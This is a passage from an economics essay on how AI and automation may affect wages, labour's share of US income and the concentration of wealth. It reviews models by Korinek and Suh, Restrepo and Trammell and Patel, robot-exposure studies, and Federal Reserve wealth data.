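How good or bad the outcome looks depends partly on assumptions about new tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that the basic tasks that make up work don't change. They argue that even a new occupation such as prompt engineering only recombines old abilities, like defining a goal, writing and judging the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, count on new tasks to restore demand for labour. If Korinek and Suh are right, new occupations protect workers only while the work requires an ability machines lack.

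The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. That household becomes very rich as its wages collapse. The simulations therefore support the third premise of the argument but do not test the fourth, which is about ownership.

The economists also test changes to the model. If minerals or other resources limit growth, wages do even worse and can collapse while the economy stagnates. If AI also speeds up innovation, the returns to both labour and capital rise. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value. A government could raise wages by slowing automation, but the economy would lose a growing part of its potential output.

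Societies might also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages can keep growing if there are enough of them.

### Wages at the cost of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages, though not about the labour share. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands too. His possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning people value it but the economy can grow without more of it.

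In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Each hour of human work then frees the computing power that would otherwise have done the job, so competition sets the wage equal to the value of that computing power. Some supplementary work may be left to people, but they earn even less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, because employers would automate the work if they earned more.

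Suppose that in the village of 100 people, one unit of computing power can do one villager's work and adds one unit of goods a year. With 100 units of computing power, the village produces 200 units of goods and half of its income goes to wages. With 9,900 units, it produces 10,000 units of goods and the labour share falls to 1 percent, although each villager still earns one unit.

In this model, wages do not fall toward zero as chips become cheaper, because a unit of computing power still produces the same quantity of goods however cheap it is to make. But a particular worker can lose out if AI becomes much more efficient at that person's work than at other work.

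Comparative advantage may protect workers less than some people hope. Under this principle of trade theory, even a country that is worse at producing everything can gain by specialising in what it does least badly. Restrepo argues that the principle does not require both trading partners to specialise. A very large partner can produce every good itself, and its costs then determine the prices at which the small partner sells. An AI economy with enough computing power would be the large partner.

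Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what workers earned before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as they did before. Since the market already uses labour efficiently, they must be earning at least as much outside the zone. But the economy in his comparison has no computing power. Today's workers already use computers, and many earn more because of them, so the proof does not guarantee that wages will stay at today's level. Its minimum resembles the one in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages fall back to their level without automation.

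Restrepo himself points out another weakness in the guarantee. Workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He replies that AI could help expand the supply of such resources, and that the total income from wages and land would still rise. But people who own no land might not share in that gain.

How painful the change is depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but AI systems lack the necessary abilities, each new ability can remove a whole category of work at once. People who still do what machines cannot will earn large premiums, but each premium disappears when AI can do the last of their tasks, and total wages can drop suddenly.

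The model's long-run results, including a labour share that approaches zero, also require enormous growth in computing power. Restrepo put the world's capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The world's computers would therefore match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while there are more than eight billion people. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

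Restrepo's most debatable assumption is that enough computing power can compensate for a missing human touch, even in work that seems to require a human. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI offered better care at any hour. This is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so where the human is part of what they want, as with a priest or a live musician. If customers accept no machine as a substitute, wages in such jobs are not limited by the cost of computing power and could rise as customers get richer. Wages after full automation therefore depend heavily on how much people will want to spend on work done by other people.

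### Industrial robots in the United States

No country has experienced full automation, but industrial robots give some evidence about partial automation. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work, to find out how the robots affected employment and wages.

A factory might buy robots because local wages are high or because its business is in trouble, and either could affect employment directly. To get a measure that reflects advances in robot technology more than these local conditions, the economists combined robot adoption in 19 industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden with each US zone's mix of industries in 1970. Suppose that European carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers, food producers add one, and other industries add none.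 A US zone with 20 percent of its workers in car plants and 10 percent in food plants then has an exposure of 2.1 robots per thousand workers.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone without exposure. Part of this loss came from local shops and services, which had fewer customers. Other regions gained because robots made goods cheaper. After allowing for such gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the national population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent.

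The main concern about the study is that the car industry, which used more robots than any other, could distort its results. The industry's share of local employment explains 67 percent of the differences in exposure between zones, so the results might reflect problems in car-making towns that had nothing to do with robots. The economists tested this by separating car robots from the rest. In one of their main comparisons, the estimated fall in employment was 0.46 percentage points for car robots and 0.37 for other robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found that the exposed zones were not doing worse between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived. These checks make the local results fairly convincing.

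The national figures are more doubtful. The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a critique of an earlier, 2017 version of the study, points out that they come from a simulation with strong assumptions about trade between regions. It also considers them small, since even the highest estimate in that version, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, amounts to about 40,000 jobs a year. By the institute's calculation, trade with China eliminated about four times as many jobs as robots did in the 2000s.

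In the same critique, the Economic Policy Institute stresses that other investment in information technology had neutral or positive effects on employment. It counts this investment as automation too and concludes that automation as a whole probably helped workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected the same effects for a different reason. In their model, equipment reduces the demand for labour only if it takes over tasks that people were doing. The two sides largely agree about the numbers but disagree about what counts as automation. For AI, the practical question is how much of it will take over people's tasks, as robots do, and how much will work more like office computers.

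Evidence from other countries is also less gloomy. Graetz and Michaels, cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo, used the same robot data to compare industries across countries. They found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

### Wage inequality since 1980

Automation can widen wage gaps between workers even if it does not lower the average wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, studied how wages changed for different demographic groups over four decades. They measured how much each group had depended on routine tasks in industries that then automated quickly. The relative wage losses of the most exposed groups account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure.

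This figure covers wage differences between groups, such as workers with more and less education, but does not explain why two people of the same age and education earn very different wages. The Economic Policy Institute had already argued in its critique that most wage inequality is between workers in the same occupation, so shifts of work between occupations cannot explain it.

Its other main objection is that the timing does not fit. Productivity and investment, which the institute uses as indicators of automation, grew quickly from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, when all groups' wages rose at a similar pace. They grew quickly again in the late 1990s, another good period for workers. Both slowed between 1973 and 1995 and again after 2002, yet inequality increased. The institute blames this increase on political decisions that weakened workers' bargaining power.

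The objection about timing has a possible answer in the task model, where slow productivity growth and rising inequality can occur together, as they did in much of the period after 1980. Productivity can grow quickly because firms create new tasks or improve existing machines, which both help workers, but it can also grow slowly while so-so automation displaces many people.

This answer depends on how well displacement is measured, and nobody can observe it directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it largely from falls in the labour share of particular industries. Weaker unions or greater market power could also lower an industry's labour share, and some of that fall might be mistaken for an effect of automation.

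## Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income in the whole US economy is now at its lowest on record, but the size of the fall depends on how the share is defined, and economists disagree about the causes.

### Two official figures

The main labour-share figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers businesses outside farming, which produced about 76 percent of US output in 2025. It excludes government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied homes, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis divides only employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country.

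The first method gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Civita's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports 49.6 percent using the second. That would make 2026 the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half of the country's income. The figure fits the department's annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, in which employees' share falls from 53.0 percent in 2021 to 51.7 percent in 2022 and 50.9 percent in 2025.

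Both agencies revise their early estimates, so a change of half a point from one quarter to the next means little. The labour bureau's first figure for the opening quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent, according to Hiring Lab, and by June it was 53.7 percent, according to Quartz (2026). For the second quarter the bureau first reported 52.9 percent, then a record low of 52.8 percent. Barr still cited 52.8 percent in a speech on November 12, Reuters (2026) reported, but the figure was already out of date. A week earlier the bureau had published 53.0 percent for the third quarter as the new record low, so it must have revised the second quarter to above that level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* series shows the share falling at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter, which puts the second at about 53.4 percent.

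### The fall since 2001

The US labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a summary of Barr's November speech in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that it briefly went higher, to 66.2 percent at the end of 1960. Popular Information reported that it was still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000.

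Labour's share of income has fallen by about eleven points since then. Phillips shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so roughly seven of those points had gone by the early 2010s. The decline then slowed, but sped up again after the pandemic. In the Commerce Department's measure, employees' share fell 3.4 points between 2021 and the third quarter of 2026, about as fast per year as the labour bureau's measure fell in the 2000s.

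If labour's share were still 63.9 percent and output were the same, American workers would earn about a fifth more than they do. Pay can still rise while the share falls, as it did over the past year, when real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent, according to Times of Oman.

The evidence from outside the United States is less clear. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, 2014) found downward trends in 42 of 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, 2020) showed that many countries include housing and self-employed people in their figures for companies. After correcting for this, it found that the share had fallen in the United States but stayed fairly stable in most other rich countries. This is consistent with the slight increases Autor and Kausik found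 outside the United States. The UN's International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share of global income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004. A large fall therefore seems to be mainly American, and an explanation should account for that.

### What counts as labour and what counts as income

An imaginary economy has an income of 100 units, divided roughly as in the United States. Businesses produce 77 units and pay their employees 38. Government and nonprofit institutions produce 15 and pay their employees 12. The remaining 8 units are the rental value of homes that owners live in. Self-employed people's work is worth 3 units. Replacing worn-out capital takes 17 units, including 2 for owner-occupied homes.

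| Definition | Labour's income | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only, whole economy | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Employees and self-employed, businesses only | 41 | 77 | 53% |
| Employees and self-employed, whole economy | 53 | 100 | 53% |
| The same, after depreciation | 53 | 83 | 64% |
| The same, after depreciation and without owners' homes | 53 | 77 | 69% |

The top two rows correspond to the two official figures. The labour share ranges from 50 to 69 percent across the rows, although everyone's income is the same in each. When the official figure is 49.6 percent, owners of capital do not have all of the other half to spend, because some of it goes to self-employed people, some to taxes on production and some to replacing old equipment.

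**Self-employment.** A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools, and no record separates the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If that is $40, a shopkeeper who works 2,000 hours a year has a labour income of $80,000, even if the shop brings in only $50,000, and the $30,000 difference counts as a loss on capital. A lawyer who works the same hours and makes $500,000 from her own practice also has a labour income of $80,000, and the other $420,000 counts as capital income. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the fall in the headline figure to this method. The Commerce Department's figure doesn't need this assumption, but it falls whenever employees become contractors,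 even if they do the same work for the same money.

The measured labour share depends partly on how statisticians treat software and other intangibles. Suppose a company adds 100 units of value a year and pays its staff 70, including 20 to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If the software counts as a running cost, output is 100 and the labour share is 70 percent. If it counts as an investment, the company has also produced 20 units of software, so output is 120 and the labour share is 58 percent. The United States began counting software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and revised its older figures to match. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, concluded that counting intangibles as investment accounts for the whole long-run decline in the US labour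 share.

The decline is still real under their result, since software earns money for the company that owns it. But the result suggests that much of the change comes from companies putting more of their income into software and research. Heavy spending on AI research can therefore lower the measured labour share before any AI system has replaced a worker.

**Depreciation.** Chips worth $1 billion that last five years lose $200 million of value a year, while a $1 billion building that lasts fifty years loses $20 million. Gross income includes the money needed to make up for these losses, which owners cannot spend without running down their capital. When companies shift from buildings to short-lived equipment, the gross capital share can rise even though owners have no more to spend. Net measures, which subtract depreciation, are better for judging who can consume what, but they depend on estimates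 of how long equipment lasts. They also undo much of the effect of counting software as investment, because software loses value quickly.

**Housing.** Statisticians treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves. A family in a house that would rent for $24,000 a year adds $24,000 to national output, and almost none of it counts as labour income. Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) examined how housing affects the long-run figures for the G7 economies. Capital's net share fell until the 1970s and then rose, ending above its 1948 level. Rognlie found that the entire overall increase came from housing. In the rest of the economy, the early fall and the later rise cancelled out.

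Rognlie's result weakens the case for attributing the long-run figures to machines. Housing gets more expensive mainly because land in desirable places is scarce, which a tax on robots would not change. Far more people also own homes than own company shares. But his result cannot explain the fall in labour's share in America since 2001, because the labour bureau's figure excludes owner-occupied homes and has still fallen by eleven points. The result also depends on starting in 1948. Since the 1970s, capital's share has risen outside housing too.

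### Technology, dominant firms and bargaining power

Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led companies to use more capital and less labour. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution above 1, and they estimated it at about 1.25. If it is 0.92, as Autor and Kausik estimated for the United States, cheaper equipment would slightly raise the labour share. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation lowers the labour share whatever the elasticity. A harder objection to both explanations is that German and Japanese manufacturers use more robots per worker than American ones and can buy the same software, so technology alone does not explain why the United States differs.

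Trade may also have contributed. Elsby and his colleagues found that the labour share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports, which suggests companies moved the labour-intensive parts of production abroad. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the year the American decline began.

David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that labour's share fell mostly because business shifted to companies that pay a smaller share of their income to workers. Suppose one highly productive company pays workers 40 percent of its income and its competitors pay 70 percent. If the productive company has a fifth of the market, the industry's labour share is 64 percent. If it grows to half the market, the share falls to 55 percent, although no company has changed how it divides its income.

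US census data support this account. Sales became more concentrated in most industries between 1982 and 2012, and in the average retail industry the four largest companies roughly doubled their share of sales. The labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, but it hardly fell within the typical company. If machines had been replacing workers in most workplaces, the labour share should have fallen in the typical company too. Technology could still be the underlying cause, because software and the internet help the best companies serve much larger markets.

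The data do not show whether these companies grew dominant by being better or by keeping rivals out. Simcha Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, favours weak competition as the explanation. He estimated what US companies needed to pay for their capital, given interest rates and depreciation, and found that this cost had fallen as a share of income, as labour's pay had. Only pure profit, what remains after paying for labour and capital, had grown. If machines were simply replacing labour, capital costs should have taken a larger share. However, his estimate of profit is large partly because interest rates fell, and companies may have required a higher return than he assumed.

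In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) attribute the fall in labour's share of income to workers' loss of bargaining power. About a third of private-sector employees belonged to a union in the 1950s, compared with about 6 percent today. Across industries and states, they linked weaker worker power to lower wages and higher profit shares. Their account also explains why US unemployment could fall very low before the pandemic without raising inflation, since workers with little power cannot demand large raises even when jobs are plentiful. An increase in companies' power over their customers would not explain this combination of low unemployment and stable inflation.

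The timing of union decline is evidence against the idea that workers' weaker bargaining power caused the fall in labour's share of income. The share of private-sector workers in unions fell by about half between the early 1980s and 2000, yet the labour share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, according to Scheid (2026), and was higher than that at the start of 2000. A general loss of bargaining power should also have lowered the labour share within ordinary companies, where Autor and his colleagues found little change.

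The explanations are hard to separate because the causes reinforce each other. A company that can automate a factory or move it abroad has more power over its workers even if it does neither. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, noted that many studies each attribute half or more of the decline to a different cause, so their combined estimates far exceed the actual decline. The superstar account has the most direct evidence because it uses records of individual companies, but it describes where the decline happened better than it explains why the superstar companies grew.

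### How much AI has contributed so far

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Employees' share of gross domestic income fell from 51.7 percent that year to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so AI could have lowered it by at most 2.1 percentage points, unless other forces were pushing it up. The share fell 0.8 points between 2022 and 2025 and another 1.3 points in 2026, when AI was spreading fast, but part of the 2026 drop has another explanation.

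The labour share equals hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour, which depends on productivity and prices. In the second quarter of 2026, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent, productivity at 1.4 percent and the price of output at 7.0 percent, so the labour share fell mainly because prices rose. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, blamed months of oil-driven inflation for offsetting pay increases, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). In the third quarter, by contrast, pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, productivity at 3.6 percent and prices at only about 2 percent. AI may have contributed to that quarter's productivity gain, but a single quarter is weak evidence.

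Scheid credits longer-run productivity gains at least in part to companies' adoption of AI. Daco says that most of the gains predate it and come from a decade of automation, capital spending and slower hiring after companies had hired too many people. Productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, close to the average since 1947. Workers kept a stable share of similar gains for most of the postwar period, so fast productivity growth does not by itself lower the labour share.

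The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that spending on data centres lowers the demand for labour, regardless of what AI can do. He says this spending is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, above all in housing construction and manufacturing. Data centres use a great deal of capital and employ very few people. If $1 billion could build either a factory with 1,000 jobs or a data centre with 100, employers would need 900 fewer workers each time investors chose the data centre. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment, and thinks real wages could conceivably fall.

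The argument would hold even if the AI in those data centres turned out to be useless. It also implies that the effect should fade if the boom ends and investors return to factories and houses, whereas jobs lost to AI are unlikely to come back.

Crowding out requires that money, workers or materials be scarce. If technology companies pay for data centres with foreign loans or with profits they would otherwise have handed to shareholders, other investment need not fall by the same amount. The effect on employment should also take time. A factory not started in 2025 would not have hired its workers until a year or two later, so the loss of permanent jobs can explain little of what has happened so far, though lost construction work would show up sooner. Hours worked in US manufacturing have risen, at annual rates of 2.6 percent in the second quarter and 1.0 percent in the third. These figures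 don't support Krugman's claim, but they don't refute it either, because it is about what would have happened without the boom.

The main reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in labour's share is that the fall began two decades before generative AI existed. Krugman says the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom, but that AI will speed up the decline. Reuters reported that Barr, in his November speech, saw some evidence that AI was adding jobs.

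## How wealth becomes more concentrated

A falling labour share matters most where few people own much capital. Wealth in the United States is already concentrated, and some economists expect AI to concentrate it much further.

### Who owns what

Every three years, the US Federal Reserve asks a sample of families what they own and owe. Barr used the 2025 round of this Survey of Consumer Finances in his November speech, *American Inequality and the Future of AI*. According to EconoTimes, he said that the richest tenth of households held nearly three quarters of US wealth, the richest 1 percent about a third, and the bottom half about 2 percent. A household needed $16.3 million to be in the richest 1 percent, while the median household had $215,000.

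In July, Barr had put the top tenth's share at only 59 percent, which is probably a slip, perhaps for 69. He cited another Fed source, the Distributional Financial Accounts, and the other wealth shares in his speech match those accounts. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives their figures for the second quarter of 2026: 32.5 percent for the richest 1 percent and 36.4 percent for the next 9 percent, for a total of 68.9 percent. The top tenth already held about 68 percent in the third quarter of 2025, calculated from the top 1 percent's share of 31.7 percent in FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* and the dollar amounts for both groups in the same database, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs.

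| Group | Survey, 2025 | Accounts, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | about 17% | 15% |
| Richest 1% | about 33% | 32.5% |
| Richest 10% | nearly 75% | 68.9% |
| Bottom half | about 2% | 2.3% |

The remaining gap for the top tenth probably comes largely from pensions. The Fed counts rights to future employer pensions as wealth in the accounts, but the survey's measure of net worth excludes them. The top 0.1 percent hold only 1.6 percent of these rights, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, and the rest of the top 1 percent hold 5.0 percent. Suppose a country has $100 of wealth besides pensions, and the top tenth owns $75 of it. If pension rights add $12, of which the top tenth holds $4, its share drops from 75 percent to 79 out of 112, or 71 percent.

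The two sources are not independent. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed uses the survey to divide national totals among groups. The Fed had to extrapolate for the quarters after the 2022 survey, so the top 1 percent's 32.5 percent share, the highest since the accounts begin in 1989, is partly an estimate. The survey also deliberately leaves out the 400 richest Americans. Barr combined it with *Forbes* magazine's list and roughly estimated that their share of US wealth had risen from 3 percent in 2022 to 4 percent.

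Beren reports that the bottom half's share of wealth was 3.5 percent in 1989, peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992 and fell below 1 percent after the housing crash. The top 0.1 percent have more than doubled their wealth since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*.

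The Fed nevertheless called wealth inequality "little changed" between the last two surveys. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects that the median net worth of the poorest quarter fell by 56 percent. Both statements can be true, because these families own so little that even large percentage losses hardly affect anyone's share of the total. A drop from $4,000 to $1,760, for example, is a 56 percent loss. Such a loss matters more for whether a family could get through a period without work. In another Fed survey that Barr cited, 31 percent of people did not have the cash for a $500 emergency.

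Income inequality fell slightly between the 2022 and 2025 surveys. Adjusted for inflation, median family income rose 7 percent and average income fell 6 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Part of the drop in top incomes may be because each survey asks about the previous year's income, and 2021 was an unusually good year for selling shares at a profit.

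### Shares and private companies

The fourth premise of the argument is about machines, but most household wealth is in other assets. Company shares, unlike houses or savings accounts, give their owners a claim on what an AI system produces, and fewer people own shares.

The richest 1 percent own about 51 percent of shares and investment funds, by Beren's figures. This overstates the concentration somewhat, because the Fed counts shares in retirement accounts separately, as pension wealth. Only 19.0 percent of families owned shares directly in 2025 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Well over half of Americans own shares if retirement accounts are included, but usually only a small amount. Barr said that the 40 percent of households above the median but below the top tenth held only 17 percent of publicly traded shares by value.

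*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives Gini coefficients of 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The figure for wealth is, if anything, too low. The Fed's wealth shares for the second quarter of 2026 would give a coefficient of 0.75 even if everyone within each of its four main groups had the same wealth, and wealth is very unequal within the groups too.

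Private companies have even fewer owners, mainly founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute this mostly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and companies prefer not to describe publicly. One of their examples, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is no longer private. It became part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, so small investors can now buy shares. But the people who owned the company while it was private had already made most of the gains. The listing also made Musk the world's first trillionaire, as Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reported.

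Because share ownership is unequal, a rising stock market concentrates wealth even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the top 1 percent own 33 percent of all wealth, shares make up 30 percent of all wealth, and the top 1 percent own half of those shares. If share prices rise by a fifth, total wealth grows from 100 to 106 and the wealth of the top 1 percent grows from 33 to 36, which is 34 percent of the new total. A crash would reverse this. Part of the recent concentration may therefore reflect investors' hopes for AI and could disappear if AI companies earn less than investors expect.

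### Higher returns to existing wealth

*Uneven Growth* (Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, 2022) proposes that automation causes a lasting concentration of wealth by raising the return to wealth, so people who already have wealth accumulate it faster.

In many standard growth models, automation raises the return on capital only temporarily. The higher return leads people to save more, and the extra capital pushes the return back down to its old level, so workers receive the lasting gains. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo change one assumption by having families occasionally lose their wealth and start again with only their earnings. The remaining owners must then accumulate wealth faster to supply the additional capital that automation requires, and they do so only if the return stays higher. Surviving fortunes therefore grow faster than before, and wages can stagnate because the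 owners of capital keep part of the gains from automation.

A small change in growth rates can make a large difference. Let *g* be the rate at which surviving fortunes outgrow the economy each year, and *p* the chance that a fortune ends in a given year. After a long time, as long as *g* is smaller than *p*, the richest fraction *f* of people own a share of about

*f*^(1 − *g*/*p*)

of all wealth, including the value of people's future earnings. If *g* is 2 percent and *p* is 4 percent, the richest 1 percent own 10 percent. If automation raises *g* to 3 percent, they own 32 percent. In the simplest version of the model, without economic growth, *g*/*p* equals capital's share of income after depreciation, so a falling labour share leads directly to more concentrated wealth. The process is slow, however. A fortune that grows one percentage point faster each year is only about 42 percent larger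 after 35 years.

Interest rates fell for decades while automation spread, which seems to contradict the theory. The economists reply that the theory depends on returns to productive capital, not on returns to safe assets such as government bonds, and they find that returns to productive capital have increased. They conclude that automation can account for part of the rise in inequality. But weak competition may also explain part of the high return on business capital. If Barkai is right that it has raised profits, owners would have grown richer even without new machines.

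AI may reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, 2025), a study from the International Monetary Fund, combines household data with a task model like those of Acemoglu and Restrepo. Earlier automation mostly replaced people on low and middle wages, but AI can also do the work of highly paid professionals. If it displaces them, wage inequality could fall. But many of these professionals can use AI to become more productive, and they own more capital than lower-paid workers, so they gain more when the return on capital rises.

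Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 and owns shares worth $2 million, while a cleaner earns $30,000 and owns nothing. AI cuts the lawyer's pay by 20 percent, to $160,000, and raises the return on shares from 5 to 7 percent. The wage gap between them shrinks from $170,000 to $130,000, but the lawyer's income from shares rises from $100,000 to $140,000, so the gap in total income stays at $270,000. A young lawyer on the same salary without shares would lose $40,000.

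In the IMF study, wealth inequality rises especially strongly when companies can choose how much AI to adopt. Companies save most by automating highly paid work, so high wages at the top lead to more automation and higher returns for owners. This can also narrow wage gaps, so a government that looked only at wages might conclude that AI was making the country more equal.

Ownership also affects whether households as a whole gain from automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which some of the profits from automation go to domestic households in proportion to their wealth and the rest go elsewhere. It compares two scenarios. With concentrated ownership, heavy displacement of low-skilled workers, poor chances of retraining and fast obsolescence, households consume less than they would without automation.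 With broader ownership, larger productivity gains and slower obsolescence, they consume more. A rough comparison with US data places the current economy near the boundary between the two. Because the scenarios differ in several assumptions, they do not isolate the effect of ownership.

### If capital replaces labour completely

Trammell and Patel make a more extreme argument about a future in which machines can do all work. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all work, though they do not predict when that will happen.

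Trammell and Patel start from the premise that AI and robots will make capital a true substitute for labour. Until now, production has mostly needed both. A carpenter with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also consider what inventors choose to improve. If a company had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Yet most inventions have saved labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Once machines can do everything, labour is no longer scarce, and capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent.

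In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but argues that the share can rise from 30 to 40 to 70 percent and then stop. It reaches 100 percent only if machines replace people perfectly, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage, or if capital keeps growing without limit while people's work keeps some value. The first condition requires an infinite elasticity of substitution, not just a high one.

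Albrecht is right that predicting a capital share of 100 percent takes stronger assumptions than predicting a rising one. But income may be almost as unequal if the share stops short of 100 percent. If everyone's capital earned the same return, a capital share of 100 percent would give income the same Gini coefficient as wealth, 0.75. Suppose instead that the capital share stops at 70 percent, earnings have a Gini coefficient of 0.4, and the people with the most capital also earn the most. The coefficient for income would then be 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.65. The highest income coefficient that Trammell and Patel found for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The difference between 70 and 100 percent matters a great deal to people who live on wages, because at 70 percent there is still a substantial wage bill, but it matters less for how unequal the society is.

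Returns would probably not rise equally for all kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house near Kansas City is not used to produce chips, robots or energy, and that the very rich will not bid for it. If the gains go mostly to company shares, income would become more unequal than wealth is today. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of where the Gini coefficient could settle.

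### Whether accumulation still corrects itself

In the past, the rich could not all get richer just by saving more. Trammell and Patel compare them to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if every owner keeps digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls and everyone else benefits. In the same way, accumulating more capital lowered its return and raised wages. Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop happening when labour no longer limits production, since new robots do not need additional workers and stay useful however many there are.

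Albrecht replies that capital also wears out and becomes obsolete. Investors keep adding to it only while its return covers the loss in value plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at about 3 percent a year. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines lose value, and for advanced AI hardware the loss could reach 30 percent a year. That hardware would then have to return 33 percent a year, however much of it people had already built.

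Suppose machines worth $100 earn their owners $40 a year, and the owners reinvest $20 of it. If the machines lose 5 percent of their value each year, the stock of machines grows by $15. If they lose 30 percent, it shrinks by $10, because the $20 reinvested doesn't cover the $30 loss. The owners could reinvest more, but anything above $40 would have to come from another source.

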